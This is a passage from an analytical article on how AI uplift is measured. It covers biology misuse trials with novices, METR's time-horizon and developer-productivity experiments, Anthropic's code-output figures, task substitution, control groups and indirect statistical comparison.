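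Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, arguing that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic skills, so inexperience is weak protection. This is expert judgment based on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience at SecureBio. They ran no new experiment, but the cell-growing results fit their argument.

Poor prompting is another plausible explanation. Some assisted participants hardly used the AI, and 40% never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of their cells. However, participants who used AI more were not clearly more likely to grow cells successfully. That estimate is imprecise, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a benefit. Even so, there is little reason to think that more prompting of the same kind would have helped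 much.

The best evidence of wrong advice is *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), in which SecureBio and RAND reanalyzed the trial using its chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks. The paper concentrates on a task in which participants had to assemble two plasmids (small rings of DNA) from a set of 17 fragments. Choosing the fragments only requires comparing DNA sequences on a computer, which takes no physical skill.

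The original analysis overstated how many participants had chosen the right materials. Of the 60 assisted participants who requested materials, 56 had asked for the correct ones, but only 12 went on to make the plasmids, so most of the failures seemed to have happened at the bench. However, the notebooks showed that many participants had requested several fragments, including the correct ones, and then used the wrong ones.

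| Stage reached in the assisted group | Participants | Share of previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Started the trial | 77 | |
| Requested materials | 60 | 78% |
| Used the right fragments | 33 | 55% |
| Also used the right assembly method | 29 | 88% |
| Made both plasmids | 12 | 41% |

Only 29 people had a chance of succeeding at the bench, so the success rate there was 41% rather than the 21% the original count implied. If all 60 had used the right fragments and method, and 41% had succeeded, about 25 would have made the plasmids instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work. Rodriguez and colleagues accept that nobody can know how many of the others would have failed anyway.

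These figures show where assisted novices failed, but measuring the AI's effect requires comparing them with the control group. The control group did better than the assisted group on only one of the trial's 22 recorded steps, which was completing this task. The difference was not statistically significant, but it may mean that bad advice cancelled out whatever help the AI gave.

The effects of poor prompts and wrong advice are also hard to separate. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models of mid-2025 handled low-quality prompts much worse than the models of 2026. The newer models also no longer make several of the serious mistakes. Wrong advice is the best-supported explanation for the plasmid task, but physical skill also mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with the right plan still failed. If better models stop giving wrong advice, a new trial could find considerably more uplift.

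To justify the inference, researchers would need to know how scores on written tests relate to uplift in the laboratory. One trial gives them only one data point on this relationship. METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the written tests that companies can repeat for every new model. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a major biology benchmark. The time a trial takes is a bigger problem than its cost, as four new leading models came out while this one was running.

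### "The AI has a one-hour time horizon, so it saves an hour"

An AI with a one-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take people an hour. The time it saves also depends on how long a person spends working with it. METR explains that converting a horizon into a speed-up would require measuring the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and writing code by hand. Measuring this requires screen recordings or detailed logs from their software.

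Suppose a task takes time *t* by hand. A person spends time *s* prompting the AI, waiting and checking the result. The AI succeeds with probability *p*, and if it fails, the person does the whole task by hand. The average time saved is then

$$p\,t-s$$

For a one-hour task and a 50% chance of success, the AI can save at most 30 minutes on average, even if prompting and checking take no time. If they take 25 minutes, the AI saves five minutes on average, and if they take 35, the person loses five. The formula also assumes that the person notices every failure, and an unnoticed mistake may take up more time than the original task.

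METR's Thomas Kwa recounts that in METR's randomised experiment of early 2025, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had slowed them down by about 20%. They were using models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a time horizon of about 50 minutes. A reader who took that horizon as time saved would have expected a large speedup.

Part of the explanation may be that the horizon measures the working time of people who don't know the project well. In METR's small comparison, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as a project's maintainers, so a task that takes a contractor 50 minutes might take a maintainer three to ten minutes. Developers who know their project well can easily spend longer than that explaining the task to an AI and checking its work.

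Today's models have far longer horizons and probably save time on many tasks that slowed those developers down. But the time saved does not grow in proportion to the horizon. If an AI's odds of success on a task equal its horizon divided by the task's length, it completes 89% of one-hour tasks with an eight-hour horizon and 98% with a 40-hour horizon. If prompting and checking still take 25 minutes, this fivefold increase in the horizon raises the average saving per task from 28 minutes to 34. The larger benefit of a longer horizon is that people can hand over longer tasks.

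Even that benefit depends on the kind of work. METR notes that some tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating, because errors are damaging or hard to spot. Halving how often a person has to step in may not halve their work, since the remaining failures tend to be more complicated. Horizons also vary greatly between fields. When METR applied its method to tasks that involve using a computer by sight, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks.

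To measure how much time AI saves, an employer could take a sample of real tasks, randomly assign which ones staff do with AI, and time them all. Where that is impractical, the employer could estimate *p* and *s* for those tasks from recordings of people at work.

### "Output rose eightfold, so uplift is eightfold"

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that in the second quarter of 2026, the company's engineers shipped code at eight times their 2021–2025 rate. Kwa instead uses 2021–2024 as the baseline, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* uses 2024 alone. These two baselines are nearly equal because the number of lines merged (accepted into the shared code) per engineer per day was flat from 2021 to 2024. Output began to rise in 2025, so including that year would raise the baseline. The Next Web also attributes the increase to the "typical" engineer,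 but the figure is an average, which a few very prolific people could push up.

AI must be responsible for much of the eightfold increase in output, since Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged as of May 2026. But the baseline is the company's own past, and there is no control group of Anthropic engineers who worked without AI in 2026. Anthropic's staff, projects and computing resources have also changed. Treating eightfold output as eightfold uplift also assumes that each line of code is worth as much as before and that engineers and researchers do nothing but write code.

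Kwa tried to work out what the figure implies for research in a note of July 2026. The aim was to estimate researcher uplift, the factor by which researchers would have to work faster at everything to match the benefit of AI. The simplest model treats research as a combination of code and other work, such as thinking, planning experiments and writing. If coding took a share β of researchers' time before AI, code output has grown by a factor *M*, and the amount of other work is unchanged, then

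$$\text{researcher uplift}=M^{\beta}$$

With *M* = 8 and β = 0.5, uplift is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. Kwa then varied the assumption about how well extra code can stand in for other research work:

| How far code can replace other work | Implied speed-up in coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very little | 23× | 17% | 2.75 |
| Moderately (the formula above) | 8× | 50% | 2.83 |
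| Quite easily | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91 |

The results are close because two effects offset each other. If more code helps little without more of everything else, researchers would spend less time coding, so only an enormous speed-up could have produced eight times as much code. That speed-up would free a lot of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers would spend most of their time coding, and a much smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

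The estimate is more sensitive to the share of time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose half because it was roughly the median of what people considered reasonable when asked, and recommends varying this share in a fuller analysis. The formula gives exactly 2 if coding took a third of their time and about 4.3 if it took 70%. Anthropic could narrow this range by publishing how its researchers spent their time.

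AI may also speed up unimportant code more than important code, and allowing for this lowers Kwa's estimate to between 2.3 and 2.7. It may also use more lines to do the same job. Ten developers in METR's early-2025 experiment wrote about 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 2.6. Dividing the eightfold increase by the two ends of that interval and applying the simple formula gives an uplift between 1.8 and 2.6.

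Kwa doubts that wordier code explains most of the rise. Code output per person was 2.5 times its old level in late 2025, when AI was already writing most of the code, and then rose to 5.8 times and later 8 times. Later models do not seem to be much wordier, so the later growth probably reflects more functionality. But some of that functionality may have little value. Kwa's colleagues at METR now produce code they would never have written by hand, such as a tool that draws the links between a project's tasks.

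Kwa concludes that researcher uplift from coding agents is probably above 2, with 2.5 a reasonable central estimate. Others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, whose comments Kwa includes, finds a doubling plausible but thinks Kwa puts too much weight on a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5-fold. The formula would then give an uplift of 1.6. But Kwa also assumed that AI doesn't help with the rest of a researcher's work. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the original 2.8 would become 3.2. The code figure is good evidence that AI makes Anthropic's researchers more productive, but it isn't enough to establish whether their output has doubled.

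People have used several other figures to describe the effect of AI at Anthropic:

| Figure | What it describes | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Code merged per person | The company's output before 2025 |
| About 4 | Research staff's median estimate of their own output with Claude Mythos Preview | The work they imagine doing without AI |
| About 2.5 | Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift | A model of research without AI |
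| Well below 2 | Anthropic's April 2026 estimate of AI's effect on its overall progress | Progress without AI, by an unpublished method |

The last two can both be right, because AI progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that progress might grow with researchers' speed raised to the power 0.55. A researcher uplift of 2.8 would then speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.8.

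Output counts can also grow much faster than productivity plausibly does. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes the company as saying it merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day in September. Few people would infer that its researchers became twelve times as productive in four months. Anthropic also replaced its code-review system during the first part of this rise, so what counted as a "change" may have shifted.

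Access to internal data does not remove the difficulty. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw a good deal of confidential evidence, much of which could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster, so outsiders can't judge those interpretations for themselves.

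Assigning access to new models by lottery, or staggering their introduction across teams, would give a firmer answer, at least about each new model's advantage over the previous one. Researchers would also have to measure something closer to the value of the work, such as completed experiments judged useful by colleagues who don't know which team had the new model.

### "This would have taken a person ten hours, so AI saved ten hours"

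When someone uses AI to finish a task in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, AI saves nine hours only if they would otherwise have done the task by hand. Often they would have done something simpler or nothing at all. When AI makes some tasks faster, people do more of them, which economists call task substitution.

METR (2026) illustrates this in a May note, using the example of an engineer who has eight hours a day to write documents and change code. AI makes the code changes five times faster but does not affect the document writing. The engineer splits the day equally between the two tasks, with or without AI.

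| | Hours each without AI | Hours each with AI | Number per day without AI | Number per day with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Code changes | 5 | 1 | 0.8 | 4 |

Without AI, the new day's work would take 4 × 1 + 4 × 5 = 24 hours. With AI, the engineer does it in eight, so by this measure AI has tripled productivity and saved 16 hours. But the engineer did less work in a day before AI. That work took eight hours and would now take 4 × 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 4.8 hours, a saving of 3.2 hours and a productivity gain of 67%.

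The gain in value lies somewhere between these figures. Suppose the engineer needs a balance of both kinds of work, and value is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of code changes. Value then rises from about 1.8 to 4, a gain of 124%.

Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, give the general version. Let $t^0_j$ and $t^1_j$ be the time task *j* takes without and with AI, and $x^0_j$ and $x^1_j$ the number of times the person does it in each case. Then

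$$\text{uplift on old tasks}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^0_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^0_j} \qquad \text{uplift on new tasks}=\frac{\sum_j t^0_j x^1_j}{\sum_j t^1_j x^1_j}$$

Under certain conditions, uplift in value is at least as large as uplift on the tasks people did before AI and no larger than uplift on the tasks they do with it. Measuring only the old tasks leaves out the benefit of switching to work that AI has made easier. Measuring the new tasks can overstate the benefit, because it counts all the effort AI saves on work that was not worth doing before. Economists have known the same result for price changes since the 1920s, from work on measuring the cost of living.

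One of the conditions is that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time to get the most value. The developers who thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down did not meet this condition. When people misjudge AI, or use it because they enjoy it, the true gain may fall outside the two limits.

The new-task figure can overstate the gain by any amount. METR uses "Cadillac task" for a low-value task that someone does only because AI has made it easy. One of the two *Formal Uplift* researchers began making personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one from a single request. Such an app might have taken months by hand. Suppose it would have taken 200 hours, takes 15 minutes with AI, and is worth two hours of the person's time. Counting the hours it would have taken by hand gives a saving of nearly 200 hours, but the person is better off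 by less than two hours.

Task substitution also affects estimates for the whole economy. Tamkin and McCrory (2025) estimated that using Claude raises productivity by about 17%. They combined the share of work for which people regularly use Claude, 11%, with an 80% reduction in the time that individual requests take. They weighted occupational tasks by how common they were before AI, which should make the estimate cautious, but METR thinks it is probably too high because the task categories are broad. For example, if people bring Claude the paragraphs it translates well and translate the rest themselves, the 80% does not apply to all translation.

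Epoch AI applied a human-hours measure to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, whose code is public. The researchers analyzed merged changes from April 2025 to June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors. For each change, three AI models estimated how long an experienced engineer would need to produce it without AI, and the researchers used the median estimate. They added up these hours for each person on each working day.

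In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these days contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours without AI. Nobody can do that much alone in a day, so if the estimates are right, AI must have contributed. The share was 2% a year earlier (two of 101 days), about 1% in the second half of 2025, and 5% in the first quarter of 2026, so the recent rise does not depend on the small first sample.

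The human baseline here consists of AI estimates rather than measurements of people. On a typical change, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the median estimates were twice as high as they should be, those 8% of days would each contain at least 12 hours of work, which a determined engineer could manage unaided. Epoch AI also had to infer from time stamps when people did the work. Someone who worked on a change for a week but recorded it all on one day would appear to have had an extraordinarily productive day.

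Even perfect estimates would give only an upper limit on the time saved, as Epoch AI points out, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built differently. To measure the time saved on usual work, researchers could have people list in advance the tasks they would do without AI, then randomly assign which ones they do with it. If people write the list expecting to have AI, it will include tasks that are worth doing only because AI makes them quick. Repeating the experiment with a list written that way would give the upper limit.

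### When a control group becomes "human performance"

The opposite mistake is to report a control group's score as what humans can do. In the Active Site trial, 6.6% of the control group completed the core tasks. The participants were novices, mostly undergraduates, so this figure doesn't measure how well trained biologists would do. It would be wrong to conclude that "humans succeed 7% of the time", or that an AI-controlled laboratory that succeeded 20% of the time would be three times better than people.

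A control group's conditions, like its members, can be unusual. Participants in the trial received no protocols and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. These conditions, like the bans on outside help and home study, affect the success rate without biasing the comparison between the two groups. But the trial was easier than real life in one way, because participants did not have to buy materials or set up a laboratory.

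The baseline is also imprecise. Five successes among 76 people are compatible with a true success rate of about 3% to 14%, even for people exactly like the participants, so an AI that succeeded 10% of the time could be better or worse than those people.

The trial's control group can still be useful as a human baseline. In a note on the trial, METR welcomed it as a baseline for novice ability, on which experts had previously disagreed. This use is reasonable if later researchers who cite the number also say that it describes novices and state the conditions under which it was measured. To compare an AI with professionals, they would need to have professionals do the same tasks.

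Readers often can't tell which people a "human" score describes. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI reports that all the models it tested beat an "average human baseline" of 40% on virology questions, without saying beside the figure who those humans were. If they were students, beating them would be far less worrying than if they were virologists. OpenAI was clearer about a set of questions on laboratory protocols, which it gave to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. All the models scored below both the scientists' median of 42% and their consensus score of 54%.

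## Comparing uplift between studies with different control groups

Two studies can report very different uplift even when people with AI do equally well in both. Suppose two teams run the invented laboratory task, and assisted novices solve 30% of the problems in both studies. The control group solves 10% in Study A and 20% in Study B. The risk ratio is then 3 in Study A and 1.5 in Study B, and the gains are 20 and 10 percentage points. Someone who read only the ratios might conclude that Study A's AI was twice as good.

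### Splitting a difference in uplift into two parts

The logarithm of the risk ratio (RR) is ln *p*₁ − ln *p*₀, where *p*₁ and *p*₀ are again the success rates with and without AI. Subtracting Study B's logarithm from Study A's and regrouping the terms gives

$$\ln \text{RR}_A-\ln \text{RR}_B=(\ln p_{1A}-\ln p_{1B})-(\ln p_{0A}-\ln p_{0B})$$

The left side is the difference in uplift. The first bracket on the right compares the two assisted groups, and the second compares the two control groups. In the example, the first bracket is zero because both assisted groups scored 30%. The second is ln 0.10 − ln 0.20, or −0.69, and subtracting it gives 0.69, the logarithm of 2. The whole twofold difference in uplift therefore comes from the control groups. The same split works for gains in percentage points, without the logarithms, and for odds ratios, with odds in place of success rates.

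Readers cannot make this split if a paper publishes only the ratio. A risk ratio of 3 could mean a rise from 1% to 3% or from 30% to 90%. If Study A's rates are 10% and 30%, all of these results for Study B would produce the same fall in the ratio from 3 to 1.5:

| Study B without AI | Study B with AI | Assisted group compared with Study A's |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | Equally successful |
| 10% | 15% | Half as successful |
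| 40% | 60% | Twice as successful |

A government worried about misuse would find the last row the most alarming.

A ratio and a difference in percentage points are together enough to recover both rates, because

$$p_0=\frac{p_1-p_0}{\text{RR}-1}$$

In Study A, this gives 0.20/2, or 10%. For the plasmid task in the Active Site trial, Hong and colleagues report a difference of −2.8 percentage points and a risk ratio of 0.846, which imply that about 18% of the control group succeeded. The formula is unreliable when the ratio is very close to 1, because small rounding errors then change the result a lot.

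The split locates a difference but does not explain it. Study B's control group could have done better for several reasons, and each leads to a different conclusion about the AI:

| Why Study B's control group did better | What follows |
|---|---|
| It had better tools, such as last year's chatbot | The two AI systems may be equally good, but the studies measured their advantage over different tools |
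| Its members were more able | Study A's AI probably helped more, since weaker novices reached the same score with it |
| The problems were easier | Study A's AI probably helped more, since novices reached the same score on harder problems |
| Half of its members secretly used AI | The true uplift is the same in both studies, and Study B's figure is too low |

### Indirect comparison through a common control

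Medical researchers meet a similar problem when trials have compared each of two drugs with a placebo but nobody has compared the drugs with each other. The simplest solution, which *Methods for Indirect Treatment Comparison* credits to Bucher and colleagues in 1997, is to compare the drugs through the placebo. The same method works for AI systems. Suppose that one trial compares system X with internet search, and another compares system Y with internet search. Then

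$$\ln \text{RR}_{XY}=\ln \text{RR}_X-\ln \text{RR}_Y$$

$$\text{Var}(\ln \text{RR}_{XY})=\text{Var}(\ln \text{RR}_X)+\text{Var}(\ln \text{RR}_Y)$$

The variances add, even though the effects are subtracted, because each trial brings its own random error.

Say that every group has 100 people. System X raises success from 10% to 30%, and system Y raises it from 10% to 20%. The risk ratios are 3 and 2, so the indirect estimate is that people are 1.5 times as likely to succeed with X as with Y. For a trial with *s*₁ successes among *n*₁ assisted participants and *s*₀ among *n*₀ controls, the variance of the log risk ratio is approximately

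$$\frac{1}{s_1}-\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{s_0}-\frac{1}{n_0}$$

This comes to 0.113 for the first trial and 0.130 for the second, a total of 0.243. The 95% interval for the estimate of 1.5 runs from 0.57 to 3.9, so Y could easily be the better system. A single trial that gave X to 100 people and Y to another 100, with the same success rates, would have an interval from 0.92 to 2.5. As a rule of thumb, an indirect comparison needs about four times as many people in total as a direct one to be equally precise.

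Comparing the 30% directly with the 20%, without using the control groups, could be misleading. Participants were not randomly assigned between the two trials, and those in the first may have been more able. According to *Relevance of indirect comparisons in the German early benefit assessment*, Bucher's method preserves the strength of randomisation because it uses only comparisons made within a trial.

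In return, it requires the trials to be alike in the ways that affect uplift. The main assumption, as *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* states, is that each treatment has the same relative effect in both trials' populations. If system X triples success among the undergraduates in one trial, it must also triple success among the office workers in the other. *Evidence Synthesis via Indirect Treatment Comparisons in the European Framework* lists common causes of failure, including differences in design, in how researchers measured the result, and in the mix of people who respond more or less strongly to treatment. When no trial has compared the two treatments directly, researchers cannot check the indirect estimate this way and have to judge how similar the trials are.

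Sometimes the assumption cannot be true. If 40% of the office workers succeed with internet search alone, no AI can triple their success rate. An effect that is constant as a ratio of success rates will generally not be constant as an odds ratio or a difference, so researchers also have to choose which of these measures they expect to stay the same across studies.

The control groups must also have had the same tools. If one control group used a search engine and the other used last year's chatbot, Bucher's method cannot connect the two trials unless someone has also compared the chatbot with the search engine. In the invented task, novices score 10% with the search engine, 24% with the old chatbot and 30% with the new AI. One trial would find that the new AI multiplies success by 1.25 compared with the chatbot, and another that the chatbot multiplies it by 2.4 compared with the search engine.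 Multiplying the two ratios gives 3, the new AI's uplift over the search engine. Each additional trial adds its own variance and assumptions to the estimate.

### What a shared human baseline can add

Suppose that experts solve 25% of the problems in both Study A and Study B. This common baseline does not make the two uplift figures comparable. If researchers divide every group's success rate by the expert rate *E*, it cancels out:

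$$\frac{p_1/E}{p_0/E}=\frac{p_1}{p_0}$$

The ratios are still 3 and 1.5.

The experts also can't serve as the common control in Bucher's method, because people weren't randomly assigned to be experts or novices with AI. In medical statistics, a comparison without a common control is called "unanchored", and *Assessing the performance of population adjustment methods for anchored indirect comparisons* warns that it rests on much stronger assumptions than a comparison with one. Here, researchers would have to assume that the two sets of novices would have scored the same without AI, or correct for every difference between them that affects their scores. The control groups scored 10% and 20%, which is a reason to doubt that the two sets would have scored the same.

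The expert baseline can help explain why the control groups differ. If similar experts scored 25% in Study A and 50% in Study B, the problems in Study B were probably easier. If they scored 25% in both, differences in the novices' ability, tools or secret AI use become more likely explanations. This evidence is not conclusive, because two tasks can be equally hard for experts but not for novices. For example, a good online video might help novices with one task but not experts, who already know what it teaches.

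A shared baseline also supports the claim that assisted novices scored five points above experts in both studies, which does not depend on the control groups. For someone who wants to know what novices with AI can now do, this may matter more than how much the AI contributed to their scores. The comparison requires the experts to have worked under the same conditions in both studies.

### The two biology studies of February 2026

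The results that Zhang and colleagues and Hong and colleagues published in February 2026 seem to contradict each other. Both teams compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, yet the headline figures were an odds ratio of 4.16 and a risk ratio of 0.79. The studies differed in much more than their results, however:

| | Zhang and colleagues | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
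| Task | Written questions and coding | Laboratory procedures by hand |
| Duration | Up to 13 hours per task | 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks |
| Main outcome | Accuracy on the tasks | Share of people who completed three core tasks |
| Attempts | One final answer | Unlimited, with test results in between |
| Assignment | Ten people alternated between conditions, 47 were in one group | All 153 people randomised |
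| Main effect measure | Odds ratio | Risk ratio |
| AI safeguards | In place | Safety classifiers off |

Zhang and colleagues' result is a risk ratio of about 3.6 and Hong and colleagues' is an odds ratio of about 0.78, but this difference in effect measure hardly matters.

Chance is also unlikely to explain the whole gap. Dividing 3.6 by 0.79 gives a ratio of 4.6, and adding the variances as in Bucher's method gives an approximate 95% interval from 1.3 to 16. Hong and colleagues' pooled estimate of 1.42 for a typical laboratory task may be a fairer comparison, since Zhang and colleagues also scored tasks one by one. Using it reduces the gap to about 2.5-fold, with an interval from 1.2 to 5.3. Both intervals are probably too narrow, because only ten people did all the written questions.

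The identity can mislead when applied to these studies. The control groups' success rates were similar, at about 5% and 6.6%, while the assisted groups' were about 17% and 5.2%. By the identity, the assisted groups account for roughly four fifths of the gap on the log scale. But the 5% is accuracy on problems and the 6.6% is the share of people who finished three procedures, so the similar figures don't show that the two control groups were equally capable.

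Some of the differences cannot explain the gap, because they would have made the laboratory result larger or the written one smaller. Turning off the safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests, should have made the AI more helpful in the laboratory. If any of Zhang and colleagues' control participants secretly used AI, the true uplift on the written tasks was larger than reported.

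The lack of full randomisation does not fully explain the difference in uplift either. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned people to the coding tasks, and one of these tasks showed the largest gain in the study. Experience with AI may have contributed to the difference. Some of Zhang and colleagues' participants had already worked on testing language models or writing prompts, whereas Active Site gave everyone only four hours of training. However, self-reported experience with AI did not predict who managed to grow cells in the laboratory.

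Duration probably matters more, because a control group can catch up given enough time and attempts. In Active Site's pipetting task, the median time to success was about two days with AI and three without, and the median number of attempts was five with AI and eight without. By the end of the trial, 82% of the assisted group and 78% of the control group had succeeded, a risk ratio of 1.05. For growing cells, the median time was 31 days with AI and 45 without. A shorter trial could have found a higher ratio on either task. Zhang and colleagues' participants had hours instead of weeks, and they had no test results that could show an answer was wrong. Even when they were 100% confident, their average accuracy was about 45% with AI and 35% without.

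The definition of success matters too. Active Site set a partial and a full standard for each of the four tasks after pipetting:

| Task | Partial success, without and with AI | Risk ratio | Full success, without and with AI | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 64.5% and 75.3% | 1.17 | 55.3% and 68.8% | 1.25 |
| Assembling plasmids | 23.7% and 28.6% | 1.21 | 18.4% and 15.6% | 0.85 |
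| Producing a harmless virus | 13.2% and 13.0% | 0.99 | 11.8% and 18.2% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 9.2% and 18.2% | 1.97 | 6.6% and 10.4% | 1.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but AI appears helpful for plasmids if success means making one nearly correct plasmid, and harmful if it means making two perfect ones. For virus production, more assisted participants met the full standard than the partial one. This was possible because the two standards used different measurements and the researchers had lowered the full standard after the trial, before they knew who was in which group. Since the choice of outcome can change the ratio this much within one trial, two trials that measure different outcomes can produce different ratios even if the AI is equally useful in both.

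Each study's main finding still holds after the comparison. The AI models of 2025 gave novices a large advantage on most of the written and coding tasks, and probably a modest one in the laboratory. A ratio measured on written problems also seems to be a poor predictor of the ratio in a laboratory.

The studies also differed in length, feedback and participants, and many of the plasmid failures began with a wrong choice of DNA fragments, which is a knowledge problem. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that AI helps with knowledge but not with manual work. To isolate the effect of manual work, researchers could randomly assign novices from one pool to work with or without AI, and test all of them on written questions about a procedure and on carrying it out.

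### Reporting every group's results

The easiest remedy is to publish each group's results as well as the effect. For a yes-or-no outcome, this means reporting the number of successes and the number of people in each group. Readers can then calculate the difference, the ratio, the odds ratio and their margins of error from figures such as 4 of 77 and 5 of 76. For scores, it means reporting each group's mean, standard deviation and size. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends reporting these figures, and giving effects in both original units and standardised form.

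Original units are important because a standardised effect is the gain divided by the spread of scores. A gain of 10 points is an effect of 0.5 if the standard deviation is 20, but 1.0 if the participants are more alike and the standard deviation is 10. Everyday descriptions can also be unclear. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) contrasts METR's early-2025 experiment, in which AI slowed experienced developers down by 19%, with one in which freelancers using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, finished a programming task "56% faster". An hour's work would take about 26 minutes if that means 56% less time, but about 38 minutes if it means 1.56 times the speed. Publishing the average minutes for each group would remove the doubt.

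Lobentanzer attributes the opposite results to task complexity, since the freelancers all built the same simple web server while METR's developers worked on large projects of their own. This is plausible, but the developers differed too, and the Copilot experiment found larger benefits for less experienced developers. Comparing group averages would not show whether the tasks or the developers explain the opposite results.

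Readers also need to know the conditions under which each study measured uplift. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that AI companies' reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a complex project. Publishing such details usually involves little effort or risk, but in misuse studies they might help an attacker. Paskov and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details only to approved readers, though this would leave everyone else unable to check the comparison.

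Gipiškis and colleagues also offer a template for stating a result, with places for the population and task, the kind of AI access, the effect and its interval, the outcome, the counterfactual, the study period and the limits of generalisation. The laboratory result and the computer-based result no longer appear to contradict each other when written this way. Among novices recruited around Boston, assignment to mid-2025 AI models changed the share who completed three laboratory tasks by −1.4 percentage points (95% interval −9.9 to 6.9), compared with the internet alone, over eight weeks. Among 57 novices working on computer-based biology problems, access to similar models multiplied the odds of success by 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87), compared with web search, in tasks of up to 13 hours.

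However, the template includes the effect but not each group's success rate. Studies A and B could both follow it correctly, reporting ratios of 3 and 1.5 "compared with internet search", and readers still would not know that the assisted groups had done equally well. Including both groups' success rates would solve this.

The template comes with 33 guidelines, and following all of them is demanding. One is to use a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims instead of the usual 0.05. If Active Site had applied this threshold to the same one-sided test, with the same 90% power, the planned number of people per group would have risen from about 75 to about 130. Gipiškis and colleagues acknowledge that some teams will struggle to follow the guidelines. They also acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether studies that follow them are better, but researchers can publish group results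 without waiting for that test.

### Shared tasks and standard control groups

Better reporting helps readers see how studies differ, and shared tasks and control groups would reduce those differences. Some of the experts Paskov and colleagues interviewed want a consortium to build a common library of tasks, so that no single team bears the cost. One expert suggested that, before a study begins, researchers ask specialists and decision-makers how well its tasks represent the real activity, and record what those people think each result would mean.

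If Study A and Study B had both used tasks from such a library, easier problems could not explain their different control scores. Better tools, more able participants and secret AI use still could. A library also has costs of its own:

- Public tasks leak, as some did in Zhang and colleagues' study, and AI developers may train on them, deliberately or not.
- A task that suits one group may be too easy or too hard for another, so a library needs several levels of difficulty.
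- If everyone studies the same few tasks, nobody learns about the others. As one interviewee pointed out, finding no uplift on one route to a weapon does not rule out uplift on the routes nobody tested.

Interviewees also suggested standard bundles of controls and baselines for common settings, such as academic research or professional services. "Internet only" would be too vague a description of a control, because it covered different rules in the two biology studies. A useful standard would specify the permitted sites and tools, whether participants may ask other people for help, and how researchers enforce the rules. It would also need regular revision, because the tools people ordinarily use keep changing.

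The main drawback of a standard control is that it may not fit the decision a study is meant to inform. A company deciding whether to release a new AI may need to compare it with last year's chatbot, and a standard control based on search engines would not provide that comparison.

Researchers can avoid this problem by including both a standard control group and one tailored to the decision. They could use the standard group to compare their results with other studies through Bucher's method, and the tailored group to answer the question the study was meant to settle. If all groups are the same size, adding the third increases the number of participants by half, which would have meant about 77 more people in the Active Site trial. Splitting the original 153 participants into three groups instead would widen the margin of error for each comparison by about 22%.

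A single team has little reason to pay for a standard control group, since most of the benefit goes to people who later compare its study with others. Paskov and colleagues therefore see a role for public and philanthropic funders, who could make a standard control group a condition of their grants and pay for the extra participants.

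## How control groups and human baselines change over time

Repeating an experiment a year later does not always give a comparable result, because the people who work without AI change too. METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, ran almost the same experiment on software developers twice. By the second time, many developers were unwilling to work without AI, and METR concluded that the data did not reliably show how much AI was helping.

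### METR's two developer experiments

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first experiment. Its 16 developers had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 tasks from those projects, including repairs and new features. The tasks took two hours on average, and METR paid the developers $150 an hour. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, the developers mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

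The researchers measured the change in working time:

$$S=\frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI forbidden}}-1$$

Developers took 19% longer when they could use AI, though they had expected it to cut their time by 24%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% cut, and machine learning experts 38%. The developers forecast how long each task would take before it was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI, and the researchers used these forecasts to adjust for difficulty.

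In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, ten of them from the first, and more than 800 tasks. By then, many developers were using agents such as Claude Code and Codex, which can carry out a whole coding task in many steps. METR (2026) reported the results separately for returning and new developers:

| | First experiment | Second, returning developers | Second, new developers |
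|---|---|---|---|
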